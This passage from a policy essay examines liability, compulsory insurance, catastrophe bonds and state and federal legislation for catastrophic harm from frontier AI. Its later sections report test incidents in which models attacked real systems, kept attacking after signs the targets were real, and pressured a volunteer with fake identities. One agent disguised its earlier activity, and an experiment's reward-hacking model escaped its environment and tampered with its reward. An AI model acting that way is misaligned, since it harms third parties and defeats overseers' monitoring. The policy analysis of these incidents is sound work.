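Critics call the limit on liability a subsidy because reactor owners do not pay for damage above it. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan did more than $90 billion of damage to the public. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the liability limit for a similar American accident, involving three reactors at one site, would be $47.8 billion. The size of the subsidy depends on how likely such an accident is. If each reactor had a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a separate $90 billion accident, the expected loss above the $16.3 billion limit for a single-reactor accident would be about $7.4 million per reactor each year. The average premium for a site with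 one reactor is only $1.1 million.

Supporters answer that the Act guarantees victims money that they might get much later, or not at all, through ordinary lawsuits. This reply is strong when the owner could never have paid $90 billion anyway. A limit of $16.3 billion takes little from the victims of a company worth $10 billion, and the other owners' contributions give them more than the company could. The reply is weaker when the owner is very rich, as the largest AI developers are.

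### Trout's mandate for frontier developers

Trout wants a requirement that is narrow in whom and what it covers but demands a lot of cover.

- Only the few developers at the frontier would have to buy it, and only for named catastrophic risks. These could include failures of critical infrastructure, harm from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and systemic failures of widely used AI agents.
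- The limit would be about $2 billion or more, and the insurer could not exclude the named risks.
- The insurer would need a high rating for financial strength and could not be the developer's own captive.

Existing insurers would probably not sell this policy, since Trout expects few or no offers of cover much above $500 million. The government could therefore encourage developers to form a mutual insurer, which would return any surplus to its members and could borrow their engineers. If developers refused, the government could make insurance companies provide the cover through a joint underwriting association, a pool for risks that the ordinary market won't take. The association's premiums would be higher, which would give developers a reason to choose the mutual.

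In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Trout, Kvist and Dattani, 2026), the mutual would enforce standards, have members review one another's incidents, and pool safety research. Insurers in the United States are already exempt from much of federal antitrust law, but not from its rules against boycotts, so the mutual could not exclude a competitor arbitrarily. It would need good evidence before refusing to cover a reckless member.

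That power to refuse matters more than the premium, which is only about a day's revenue for the richest developers. They could also pay a $2 billion claim themselves, so the mandate would not reduce their judgment-proof problem. But a developer that could not legally operate without cover would have to meet the insurer's conditions. The mutual's board would consist of competitors, who might enforce those conditions strictly against a rival or agree to be lenient with one another. Trout expects peer pressure to make members stricter, as it has in other industries' mutuals.

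### Why a broad mandate would do less

Trout compares this with a law that would require many developers and business users to carry about $100 million of coverage for a wide range of harms, and would let insurers write exclusions. Several insurers would probably compete to sell such policies. To win customers and collect claims data, they might charge too little, put only modest effort into studying the risk, and wait to see what claims came in. They would almost certainly exclude catastrophes.

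The largest developers would meet the requirement through captive insurers, which would have no reason to fund research that helps the whole industry. Even if the law prohibited catastrophe exclusions, a $100 million limit would give insurers little reason to hire specialists. One industry insider told Trout that the task might land on "someone's already crowded desk."

A broad mandate would help some victims of ordinary accidents and clarify which policies cover AI. But Trout objects that it would barely change the catastrophic risks, where developers' incentives are worst.

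### Can insurers price a catastrophe that has never happened?

The most common objection to compulsory insurance is that nobody can calculate the premium. Trout's case studies suggest that insurers do reasonably well with rare disasters they know they are covering, but very badly with ones they have not considered.

Before September 11, 2001, American insurers typically included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge, even after earlier attacks had cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The September 11 attacks caused $32.5 billion of insured losses, and insurers then excluded terrorism or raised prices steeply. Chicago's O'Hare Airport had to pay more than 275 times as much as before for each dollar of coverage.

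Life insurers had used records of past epidemics to plan for a year with many extra deaths, and most came through the COVID-19 pandemic fairly well. Business interruption insurers had not foreseen long lockdowns. Many believed their policies excluded pandemics, and some lost that argument in court. Trout attributes cyber insurers' heavy losses in 2020 and 2021 to the same lack of foresight.

If the pattern holds for AI, making insurers consider specific disasters in advance should improve their prices. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster to Estimate Its Costs* (Carpenter, 2026) notes that the federal government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. The exercise would help insurers price an AI-assisted attack on the power grid, which experts can already describe, but not a disaster that nobody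 thought to list. An insurance mandate limited to named risks would not cover that disaster either.

Estimates of losses from a catastrophic cyberattack depend heavily on what is counted. A 2019 study put insured losses in the United States at $23.8 billion, and a 2023 study estimated losses of $30 billion in a year so severe that it is expected once in 250 years. Another 2023 study, which included all economic losses over five years, estimated $1.1 trillion. An insurer needs to estimate only the part it would pay. If its coverage is capped at $2 billion, it has to judge how likely a catastrophe is, but not whether the damage would be $50 billion or $5 trillion.

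The same limit means that a developer would save nothing on its premium by reducing the damage from $5 trillion to $50 billion.

Weil argues that insurers only need a price at which they are willing to sell coverage, and can charge more when they are unsure. Suppose they think the yearly chance of a $2 billion claim is between 1 and 5 percent. Expected claims are then between $20 million and $100 million a year, and a premium of $200 million would cover either. But if a developer lowered its true risk from 5 percent to 1 percent, its expected claims would fall by $80 million a year, and an insurer that couldn't detect the change would not give it a matching discount.

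### A small pool whose losses may come together

Car insurers can predict next year's claims because they cover millions of drivers. A mutual insurer for frontier AI developers might have five members. If each had a 1 percent chance per year of a $2 billion claim, expected claims would be $100 million a year, but there would be almost a 5 percent chance of at least one claim in the first year. Even if every member paid a $200 million premium that year, the mutual would have only $1 billion in premiums, half the amount of a single claim.

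The pool could make up the difference by charging every member after an accident, as nuclear owners do. Each of the five members would owe another $200 million, which Anthropic could easily afford but a small developer might not. American Nuclear Insurers deals with the same problem partly by spreading a large loss over many years of future premiums.

Trout concedes that pooling works poorly for such risks and says it is not the main purpose. An insurer with billions at stake has a strong reason to study the danger and inspect its members, and it can inspect five companies closely. That answers the objection as far as prevention is concerned, but money must still be available to compensate victims.

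Correlated losses are harder to deal with. A meltdown at one nuclear plant does not usually damage another, but one method of getting past safeguards might work on several developers' models in the same week. Each of the five members could then have a $2 billion claim, and the mutual would owe victims $10 billion while its members' share prices were collapsing. CSIS cites a 2025 assessment by the Geneva Association that tested generative AI against nine standard criteria for an insurable risk. Generative AI failed three outright: the largest possible loss, the frequency of losses, and how much the insurer can find out.

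### Government as the last insurer

The government is the remaining source of money for losses that private insurers cannot cover. CSIS wants Congress to prepare a layered federal backstop modeled on Price-Anderson, but to introduce it in stages. *Reinsuring AI* (2025) proposes compulsory private insurance for frontier developers, an industry pool for recurring, non-catastrophic losses, and federal reinsurance for the most extreme events.

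Public money brings back moral hazard, since a developer that expects taxpayers to pay for a disaster has less reason to prevent one. Trout considers flat-rate public funds the worst arrangement. The American fund for oil spills, for example, gets its main income from a fixed tax on each barrel, so a careful oil company pays the same rate as a careless one. Tran (*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, 2026) also asks why the public should underwrite a private technology. Governments have compensated people injured by vaccines because vaccination benefits everyone, but it is less clear that a commercial chatbot does.

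In an earlier proposal, Trout tries to avoid the moral hazard by making developers pay the government a fee based on their own risk. In the example above, a developer with $131 billion declined to buy a $2 billion safety measure that would have halved a 1 percent chance of a $1 trillion loss. If the fee equaled the expected loss, buying the measure would cut it from $10 billion to $5 billion, so the developer would buy it. The government would not need to hold $1 trillion for this to work, because the fee changes behavior like a tax. This is the only one of the designs that could make a developer pay for the full risk of a trillion-dollar loss before it happens.

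It depends on someone estimating that risk. Trout would survey experts, including the developers, using a scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an estimate and predicts what the others will say. The method rewards answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted, which gives experts a reason to report their real opinion even if they think it is unpopular. But a developer whose answer could lower its own fee by $1 billion would have a much stronger reason to give a low estimate, so the survey would have to limit each company's influence on its own fee. A legislature would also have to approve a fee of billions of dollars a year for a disaster that has never happened.

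### Insurers instead of certifiers

Several bills would have private organizations check frontier developers' safety. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers. Some related proposals would also give certified companies legal protection. Under most of these proposals, the developer chooses and pays its own verifier. Weil compares such verifiers to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which competed for business from the companies whose securities they rated.

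Weil would have insurers decide which developers to approve, because they lose money if they approve a dangerous one. Underwriters Laboratories, which tests electrical products, is a good precedent. It began in 1894 with support from fire insurers, who needed to know which equipment could cause fires in the buildings they covered. The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay claims, and neither task requires it to judge an AI model.

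A policy would cover the developer's whole business for a year. The insurer would reassess the policy after a major change, such as a new frontier training run or a decision to publish a model's weights. These reassessments would fix one weakness of annual underwriting, which is that the insurer may never examine most of the models it covers.

An insurer can also be judgment-proof (unable to pay the damages it owes), so Weil accepts that an insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor for the most extreme risks. Weil would therefore require insurers to disclose their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones, and keep public oversight of the risks that premiums don't reflect.

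### Catastrophe bonds

A developer could also buy protection from investors through a catastrophe bond. The investors put money into a separate company, which holds it in safe assets, and the developer pays them a high yearly return. If a specified disaster happens, the money goes toward the losses, and the investors may get nothing back. Insurers have long used such bonds for hurricanes and earthquakes. One advantage over an ordinary policy is that the money is set aside in advance, so the seller cannot go bankrupt before it pays.

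Reti and Weil (2026), in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, apply this to frontier AI. They assume an expected loss of 2 percent of the investors' money each year and add four to six times that amount to compensate for uncertainty. The developer would pay

2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14%

of the money each year. If five developers each paid $10 million, the total of $50 million would support about $350 million to $500 million of cover. Reti and Weil think the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years.

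The bond needs a clear trigger. If it paid out only after a court awarded damages, the payment would be accurate, but victims would wait years for it. A measurable event, such as a model gaining control of more than a certain amount of resources, would release the money sooner, but the payment might not match the harm. Reti and Weil suggest combining the two, so that the event moves the money into escrow and a court later decides who gets it.

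An AI catastrophe would also hurt technology shares, so investors would lose on the bonds just as the rest of their portfolios fell. Some could offset this by betting against AI companies, but others would demand a higher return. The yearly payment would depend on an independent index of developers' safety practices, to reward safer developers. If the developers paid for the index, its compilers would face the same problem as Weil's certifiers.

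### The highest layer

The largest layer in any of these schemes comes from the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, which Congress passed after the September 11 attacks. Once insurers have paid their share, the federal government covers most of the remaining insured losses, up to a combined limit of $100 billion a year. The program is a promise to pay rather than a fund, and it applies only to terrorism. Congress could create a similar program for AI and, as Weil points out, could set a higher limit. At the current limit, the program would cover 10 percent of a $1 trillion loss.

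## Laws that would strengthen or weaken liability

Compulsory insurance does little if courts rarely hold developers liable. Legislatures can change how often developers are liable and for how much, and proposals from 2026 would do so in opposite directions. Two of them use almost the same threshold, a disaster that kills 100 people or does $1 billion of property damage. One would make developers pay for such a disaster however careful they had been, and the other would have excused nearly all developers from liability for it.

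### Strict liability for catastrophes

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on catastrophic risks from technology, published a model bill in July 2026 for legislators to adopt. It would make a frontier developer strictly liable if its model killed at least 100 people, seriously injured at least 500, significantly disrupted critical infrastructure or caused at least $1 billion in property damage. The bill covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The table, based on the institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), shows which obstacles the bill would remove.

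| Obstacle for victims | What the model bill would do |
|---|---|
| They must prove carelessness or a defect | Make the developer liable without either |
| The developer blames the model | Rule out that defense, as California already has |
| Several developers blame one another | Let victims collect everything from any one of them, which can then recover the others' shares |
| The terms of use require arbitration or waive liability | Bar both |
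| Contracts make business customers cover the developer's losses | Make those terms void |
| The deadline for suing passes before the harm appears | Allow six years from the discovery of the injury |

Removing the need to prove fault would help most after a new kind of accident, when nobody can name the precaution the developer should have taken. It would also strengthen deterrence for losses a developer can afford. In the earlier example, where an extra month of testing cost $250 million, making liability certain would double what the developer saves by waiting to about $248 million, almost enough to justify the delay.

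For a $1 trillion loss, the change would matter much less, because strict liability does nothing about damages that a company cannot pay.

The high threshold partly addresses the objection that strict liability would make chatbots refuse ordinary medical questions, since one person's overdose would not meet it. But the bill counts harm over any 12-month period as well as in a single event. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users could be linked to 100 suicides in a year, and its developer might then be strictly liable for all of them. Legislators who want to cover only sudden disasters would have to word that provision carefully.

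Victims would also still have to prove that the model caused the harm, and their proof may depend on the developer's logs. American companies must generally preserve relevant evidence once they expect a lawsuit, but by then they may have deleted it. A legislature could require developers to keep records of serious incidents for six years, to match the deadline for suing, and let courts presume causation if the records are missing. Keeping every conversation that long would seriously threaten users' privacy, so the duty would have to be narrower.

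Other bills address smaller injuries. Munis (2026) reports in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* that Illinois's SB 3261 would make developers liable if a model caused a child's death, bodily injury or severe emotional distress. Including distress is important because ordinary negligence law often gives a child no compensation for it. Munis also reports that Weil has worked with legislators in New York and Rhode Island on bills to increase developers' liability. In Congress, Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports, a House Democrat released a draft in October 2026 that would make it easier for injured people to sue developers.

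### Immunity for the largest disasters

Illinois was also considering SB 3444, which OpenAI supported. Under the bill, a developer would not have been liable for killing or seriously injuring 100 or more people, or for more than $1 billion of property damage, unless it had caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. To qualify, the developer would have had to publish a safety protocol and a transparency report. The protection would have covered disasters involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

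The bill would have removed developers' liability for the deadliest accidents, where they most need a financial incentive to take care. If courts awarded $10 million for each death, a developer whose carelessness killed 99 people would owe $990 million, but one whose carelessness killed 100 would owe nothing.

The requirements for immunity were also light. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), a developer could meet the publication requirements by agreeing to follow the European Union's safety rules or by making a suitable agreement with a federal agency. Several developers had already signed the EU's code of practice and arranged for federal testing, so they might have qualified with little new work. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that the law on highly dangerous activities typically ignores the defendant's state of mind, and that intent would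 be very hard to prove.

OpenAI said Illinois's SB 3444 would reduce the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology. Anthropic opposed the bill, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability," and supported SB 3261. The Illinois Senate extended SB 3444's committee deadline three times, then on May 22, 2026, sent it back to the Assignments Committee, where it stalled.

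Illinois did enact a different law on July 6, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315). It requires large developers to report risks from their models, according to WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026).

Legislatures can also weaken liability with caps. Many states already cap punitive damages or compensation for pain and suffering. A cap on pain and suffering matters a great deal when a child dies, because the child had no wages for the family to lose. Weil proposes that courts use punitive damages to charge developers for uninsurable risks, but a cap on those damages would prevent this.

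### California's choice of disclosure

A 2024 California bill, SB 1047 by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have strengthened liability by requiring developers of the most expensive models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. The attorney general could have sued a violator for up to 10 percent of what it had spent on computing power to train the model, or about $10 million for the cheapest model covered. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Anthropic first asked for changes, including limits on the state's power to sue before any harm occurred, and later said the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

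In September 2025 Newsom signed Wiener's next attempt, SB 53, which covers safety plans and incident reports. It limits financial penalties to $1 million, which Anthropic earns in about eight minutes. Schwarcz and Wolff point out that this limit applies even to an incident that kills more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage.

The limit applies to penalties for violating SB 53 but not to damages in a victim's lawsuit, where the published plans can still help the victim.

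Schwarcz and Wolff think California chose wisely, because greater liability would give insurers a larger role in choosing safeguards before incident reports had shown which ones work. That is a good argument for requiring disclosure, but it doesn't justify such low penalties, because a $1 million penalty would do little to deter a developer that wants to hide an incident.

### Federal preemption and the new Congress

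Congress could preempt, or override, all of these state laws. Preemption is especially important here because most tort law is state law. If Congress preempted victims' state claims without creating federal ones, victims could be left with no claim.

The wording of a federal law determines whether it blocks state lawsuits. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a ban on additional state "requirements" for certain federally approved medical devices also blocked patients' lawsuits over their safety. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), it let a patient sue a drug company despite federal approval of the drug's label, because Congress had not preempted such claims. An AI law that overrode state "requirements" for model development could, as in *Riegel*, block negligence suits even if its sponsors never mentioned them.

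President Trump warned states in late 2025 not to regulate AI, but *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026) found that Illinois and others were doing so anyway six months later. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would preempt state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The preemption would apply to laws on AI development (GovTech, *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years*, 2026). It could therefore cover California's nuisance claim over OpenAI's testing, though perhaps not a family's claim about a chatbot's conversations with a child.

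*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that combined preemption with a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models. If victims could sue for breach of that duty, those suits could replace some of the state claims lost to preemption. If only a federal agency could enforce the duty, victims would depend on the agency to act.

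OpenAI and Anthropic both want a federal law but disagree about what it should replace. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes preempting state laws on "the same frontier safety risks" once a comprehensive federal framework is in place. It also says liability rules should not provide "blanket safe harbors," meaning complete legal protection. That position would still allow a law like SB 3444, which had an exception for recklessness.

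Khan (2026), in an annotated version of the same document for the Institute for Security and Technology, calls the line on safe harbors "a stance rather than a standard." The line doesn't specify who could sue, how careful a developer must be, or whether following the federal rules would prove that the developer had been careful. Khan also warns that Congress can preempt state law in a day, while the federal government may need years to develop tests and hire evaluators. If preemption came first, neither system would work in the meantime.

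Anthropic (2026) rejects preemption unless the federal law is at least as strong as its own proposals, and even then wants state statutory and common-law claims to survive. Following the federal rules would give a developer no immunity and no presumption that it had been careful. Anthropic would also make penalties rise with a company's worldwide revenue. Of the two companies' proposals, Anthropic's is much better for people who want to sue. But safety advocates said a bill Anthropic had drafted would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic promised to revise it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

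Dario Amodei's latest proposals mostly concern action before harm occurs. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, limits on how fast AI systems improve themselves, and pacing the development of frontier AI. The list omits liability, which doesn't contradict Anthropic's support for keeping state claims but suggests that Amodei does not expect lawsuits to control the most dangerous developments. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports an unfavorable reception for the proposals outside Anthropic.

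Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January, but President Trump can veto their bills. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) sees this as a chance for light regulation, because anything stricter would have to survive a veto. A compromise might well give Democrats some safety rules and the administration the preemption of state law it has wanted. For people injured by AI, the details of that preemption could matter more than the new rules. Until Congress acts, state law remains in force.

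### Protection in return for certification

Some proposals would weaken liability only for developers that pass a safety check. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that a government commission license private bodies to write safety standards. Developers could choose to join one of these bodies, which would audit them every year. Certified developers would be protected from tort claims over other people's misuse of their models. A developer would lose that protection if it stopped complying or was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

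In the careless development case, the victims could still sue because the worm escaped from the company's own test. If a criminal had instead used a certified model to build the worm, the victims would have to show at least gross negligence. The bank-hacking case is harder to classify because the user only told the model to make money, but the developer might argue that letting an agent do so unsupervised was misuse.

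Ball also suggests weaker versions of the protection. For example, it could end when property damage reached $500 million, or courts could presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. The $500 million limit would keep developers liable for the disasters that SB 3444 would have excused.

Fathom, a nonprofit where Ball was a fellow, turned the idea into model legislation. Weil reports that California's version, SB 813, failed this session, while Virginia has told a state commission to study the idea. In spring 2026, Connecticut created a multi-year pilot. Its consumer protection department may approve up to five certifiers, and certification will help a company in court without fully protecting it. This is safer than immunity because a court can still find that the certifier missed something.

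Developers would typically choose and pay their certifiers, which gives certifiers a reason to be lenient. Suppose legal protection is worth $200 million a year to a developer, and meeting the required standards costs $100 million a year with a strict certifier but $10 million with a lenient one. Both certifiers provide the same protection, so the developer saves $90 million a year by choosing the lenient one. Weil adds that a company with legal protection has a reason to do whatever earns that protection, but less reason to look for other ways to reduce risk.

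Ball's main remedy is to let the government revoke a negligent certifier's license, which would remove protection from all its customers. In the example, the developer would still prefer the lenient certifier unless revocation were at least 45 percentage points more likely each year than with the strict one. The government might also hesitate to revoke a license if that would expose several careful companies to lawsuits. To know when a certifier had been too lenient, the government would need much of the expertise it was trying to hire from outside.

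Anthropic suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the good ones to developers at random, perhaps paying them from a common industry fund. This is a better remedy because evaluators could not win customers by being lenient. Khan questions the need for private certifiers, since there are only about five frontier developers and the government could assess them directly. Weil would give the job to insurers instead.

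### Innovation, small firms and open models

Ball argues against liability for misuse by comparing AI to the phone network. A fraud victim cannot sue the phone company whose lines the criminal used, and AI may become just as basic to the economy. Ball argues that nobody could afford to develop AI if developers had to pay for everything people did with it. Ball also worries that plaintiffs would sue the richest company instead of the one most at fault. If a harmful agent from a small Chinese startup ran on Anthropic's model, for example, they would probably sue Anthropic. One bad ruling could then delay American developers by months while Chinese competitors continued.

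The analogy is weaker than it looks because an AI model can write the fraudster's script and find the victims, which a phone line can't do. Negligence law also makes a developer pay only for harm that reasonable care would have prevented, not for every misuse. Ball acknowledges that many of the industries with this kind of protection are among the most heavily regulated in America, but frontier developers would receive it before they had comparable regulation.

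Ball's argument about cost is stronger. Only about half of the money paid in tort cases reaches victims, compared with an estimated 85 percent in the federal program for vaccine injuries. This is a serious problem for compensating victims but less of one for deterring developers, because deterrence depends on how much the developer pays rather than who receives it.

Liability laws could help or hurt small firms, depending on which companies they cover. The Future of Life Institute's bill would exempt companies that only build products on a frontier model, and would stop the model's developer from shifting its liability to them. But a threshold of 10²⁶ operations will cover more companies as computing becomes cheaper, and a startup that crosses it could face strict liability with little money to pay. Anthropic's proposed threshold for regulation is lower, at 10²⁵ operations, but it also requires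 more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or $1 billion in yearly research spending. A similar test would exempt most startups from a liability law, including dangerous ones. Critics of the Illinois reporting law similarly complain that it harms innovation and "picks winners" (Reed (2026), in *Pritzker signs AI regulation critics say harms innovation, ‘picks winners’*).

Stricter liability would burden developers of open models most. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot monitor users or stop them from removing the safeguards. Ball argues that any liability rule would therefore come close to strict liability for such models, because a plaintiff could always argue that keeping the weights private would have been safer. The Future of Life Institute would impose strict liability explicitly, holding the developer liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophes, including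 those caused by modified versions of its model.

Five years of that exposure could lead American companies to stop publishing their most capable models, and researchers and small firms would lose models they can run and study themselves. Chinese developers could keep publishing theirs, since American victims would struggle to collect damages from them. But a developer cannot take back a dangerous model after publishing it, so liability can prevent harm from its release only by influencing the decision to publish.

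## Whether smaller incidents can trigger correction before a catastrophe

The best argument for relying on after-the-fact control is that small harms usually come before large ones. For example, a model might break into one company's computers years before any model could shut down a power grid. If that company sues and developers fix the problem, the larger disaster may never happen. This works only if five things are true:

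1. Smaller incidents, or precursors, happen before the catastrophe.
2. Someone learns of them and can sue.
3. They have the same causes as the catastrophe would.
4. The remedy removes those causes.
5. The correction arrives before the catastrophe does.

A simple model shows how these conditions combine. Suppose precursors occur at random λ times a year on average and catastrophes μ times a year, and correction takes D years after the first precursor. The chance that the correction arrives before the first catastrophe is

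λ / (λ + μ) × e^(−μD)

The first factor is the chance that a precursor comes before a catastrophe, and the second is the chance that no catastrophe happens during the D years that correction takes. If precursors happen every two years on average, catastrophes happen every twenty, and correction takes three years, the chance of correction before a catastrophe is 78 percent. But if only one precursor in ten leads to a lawsuit, λ for the courts falls to one every twenty years, and the chance falls to 43 percent. If the remedy would also prevent only half of the possible catastrophes, the chance falls to about 22 percent.

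These rates are invented. The formula also holds them constant, so it understates the cost of delay if the danger is growing.

### The test incidents of 2026

At least one kind of precursor has already occurred. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on July 21, 2026, CNAS's *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* (2026) predicted that future failures would have far greater consequences as models became more capable. Over the next two months, Anthropic, Meta and Google acknowledged that their models had also entered real organizations' systems during security tests. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported similar behavior in one of its own tests.

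In the companies' tests, the models were supposed to attack only simulated targets, but a setup mistake left them connected to the internet. The same outside firm, Irregular, was involved each time. AISI, by contrast, had allowed internet access on purpose. The table draws on Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and its later reports, Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026), Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026) and AISI's *Incident Report*.

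| Incidents | How they came to light | Known harm | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: four, the earliest in January | Anthropic searched its test records after OpenAI's disclosure | Stolen credentials and user data, and deleted records | Anthropic stopped its cyber tests the day the search began, and had live monitoring within six weeks |
| Google: three, in May | Irregular told Google in late July; the press reported them in September | Access to protected systems; Google says there was no damage | Irregular changed its testing process |
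| Meta: one | The press reported it in August, and Meta confirmed it | Reportedly, changes to a company's internal systems | Irregular said it had no open issues left and planned to publish advice |
| AISI: ten test runs in late July | AISI's security staff noticed unusual data transfers | Attempts to deceive real people, but no resulting harm that AISI could find | AISI stopped the tests within about an hour, and later tightened internet access and monitoring |

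Once developers knew of the problem, they acted much faster than a court could have. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reported that by August 31 the company had a monitor that blocks escape attempts as they happen, had set rules for outside testers, and had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. AISI no longer enables internet access by default in its cyber tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

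Discovery took much longer. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 test runs but missed the January intrusion, which the company found in August while collecting records for METR, an independent evaluation group. If someone had noticed that intrusion in January and warned other developers, Google might have avoided its own in May.

It is hard to say how much the prospect of liability contributed to these changes. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to begin its search two days later. By early August, Republican attorneys general had asked OpenAI to preserve documents, so every developer had reason to expect legal trouble. But the companies also had to protect their reputations, and they needed working tests to release their next models.

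### Whether the victims could sue

A victim has to know about an intrusion before it can sue. The two organizations that Anthropic had reached by July 30 had not noticed the intrusions, so their ability to sue depended on Anthropic telling them.

Victims of smaller incidents would not easily recover their losses in court. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets the victim of an intrusion recover the cost of responding to it if the victim's losses reach $5,000 in a year. But the Act excludes claims over negligent software design and requires intentional access, so a developer would argue that no person had intended the intrusion. The rule against recovering purely financial losses is an obstacle to ordinary negligence claims. The company whose records a Claude model deleted has a better case, at least if the court treats data as property.

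The amounts may also be too small to justify a lawsuit. Suppose a company spends $40,000 investigating an intrusion. Suing Anthropic could cost more than that, and Anthropic might offer to pay the bill in return for confidentiality. The press reports about Meta and Google mention no lawsuit by a victim, but they appeared within days of the companies' confirmations. Nobody had yet named the victims described in ABC7 San Francisco's *Meta says AI model hacked into another company's systems during cybersecurity testing* (2026) and TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026).

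AISI's case is the most worrying here. An agent running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting it. The volunteer refused, which left almost nothing to sue over, so the developer would have avoided liability even though the model was no safer. AISI concluded that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

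Government lawsuits can fill part of this gap. California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack without having to show that the state had lost money. The punitive damages Weil proposes would also make developers pay more for a near miss, but only if a plaintiff with a compensable injury wins first.

Lawsuits could also make smaller incidents harder to find out about. Anthropic wrote that it and Irregular could have prevented the intrusions, or at least made them less likely, with better checks and monitoring. A plaintiff's lawyer could quote that admission, so the next developer to have an incident may disclose less. Google did not announce its incidents when Irregular told it about them, and confirmed them only on September 18, after *The Wall Street Journal* had found out.

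### Whether small incidents share causes with a catastrophe

In the companies' tests, someone left an internet connection open, and the model attacked the real systems it found. The connection is easy to fix, but correcting the model's behavior would do more to prevent a catastrophe.

Anthropic's July report said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's alignment, meaning its tendency to act as its developers intend. Anthropic revised this explanation on September 9, after rerunning parts of the most serious incident with clearer signs that the targets were real. In the reruns, Mythos 5 kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thought its models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had been reckless in pursuing their task.

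A judge who relied on the July explanation might have ordered Anthropic to seal its test networks. That would have prevented the same accident without making the model any less reckless. A capable model can also break out of a sealed test environment, as OpenAI's agents had already done.

There is some evidence that this recklessness could contribute to much worse accidents. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often attacked in simulations even in cases where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The paper found similar results in other developers' models.

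An experiment at Anthropic provides more direct evidence that small incidents and catastrophes can share a cause. Researchers trained a model on 80 flawed environments that let it earn high scores by cheating. In simulations, the model then broke out of its test environment and attacked outside systems. It also tampered with its own reward function and, to satisfy a grader, gave advice on making bioweapons. The model had not behaved this badly before the training. A developer that fixed its training environments because of a small break-in might therefore also reduce the risk of a catastrophe.

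Anthropic could not find a single root cause for the behavior in the real incidents. A court can order a company to install a monitor, but it can hardly order the company to remove a cause that nobody has identified. In one simulated test, two newer models still took a severely harmful action about 30 percent of the time, down from about 80 percent for Mythos 5.

Precursors may also be a biased sample of the dangers, because people only learn from failures they can see. In the four incidents, Anthropic found no attempt by its models to hide what they had done, but in AISI's test the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless after someone challenged it. A more capable model with harmful goals might hide its actions well enough that no one noticed a precursor. A break-in during a test also teaches developers little about other kinds of catastrophe, such as a terrorist using a model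 to design a pathogen.

### Aviation and asbestos

Commercial aviation is the usual example of an industry that learns from its accidents. On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles Airport near Washington hit a mountain in Virginia after its crew misunderstood an instruction, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood a similar instruction and narrowly missed the same terrain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

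The government responded with a national reporting system, which NASA has run since 1976. Pilots can report their mistakes confidentially, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) generally waives penalties for unintentional violations reported within ten days. Federal law also keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports out of damages suits. Aviation learns from near misses partly by separating investigation from liability. A similar system could have let one AI developer warn the others in January 2026.

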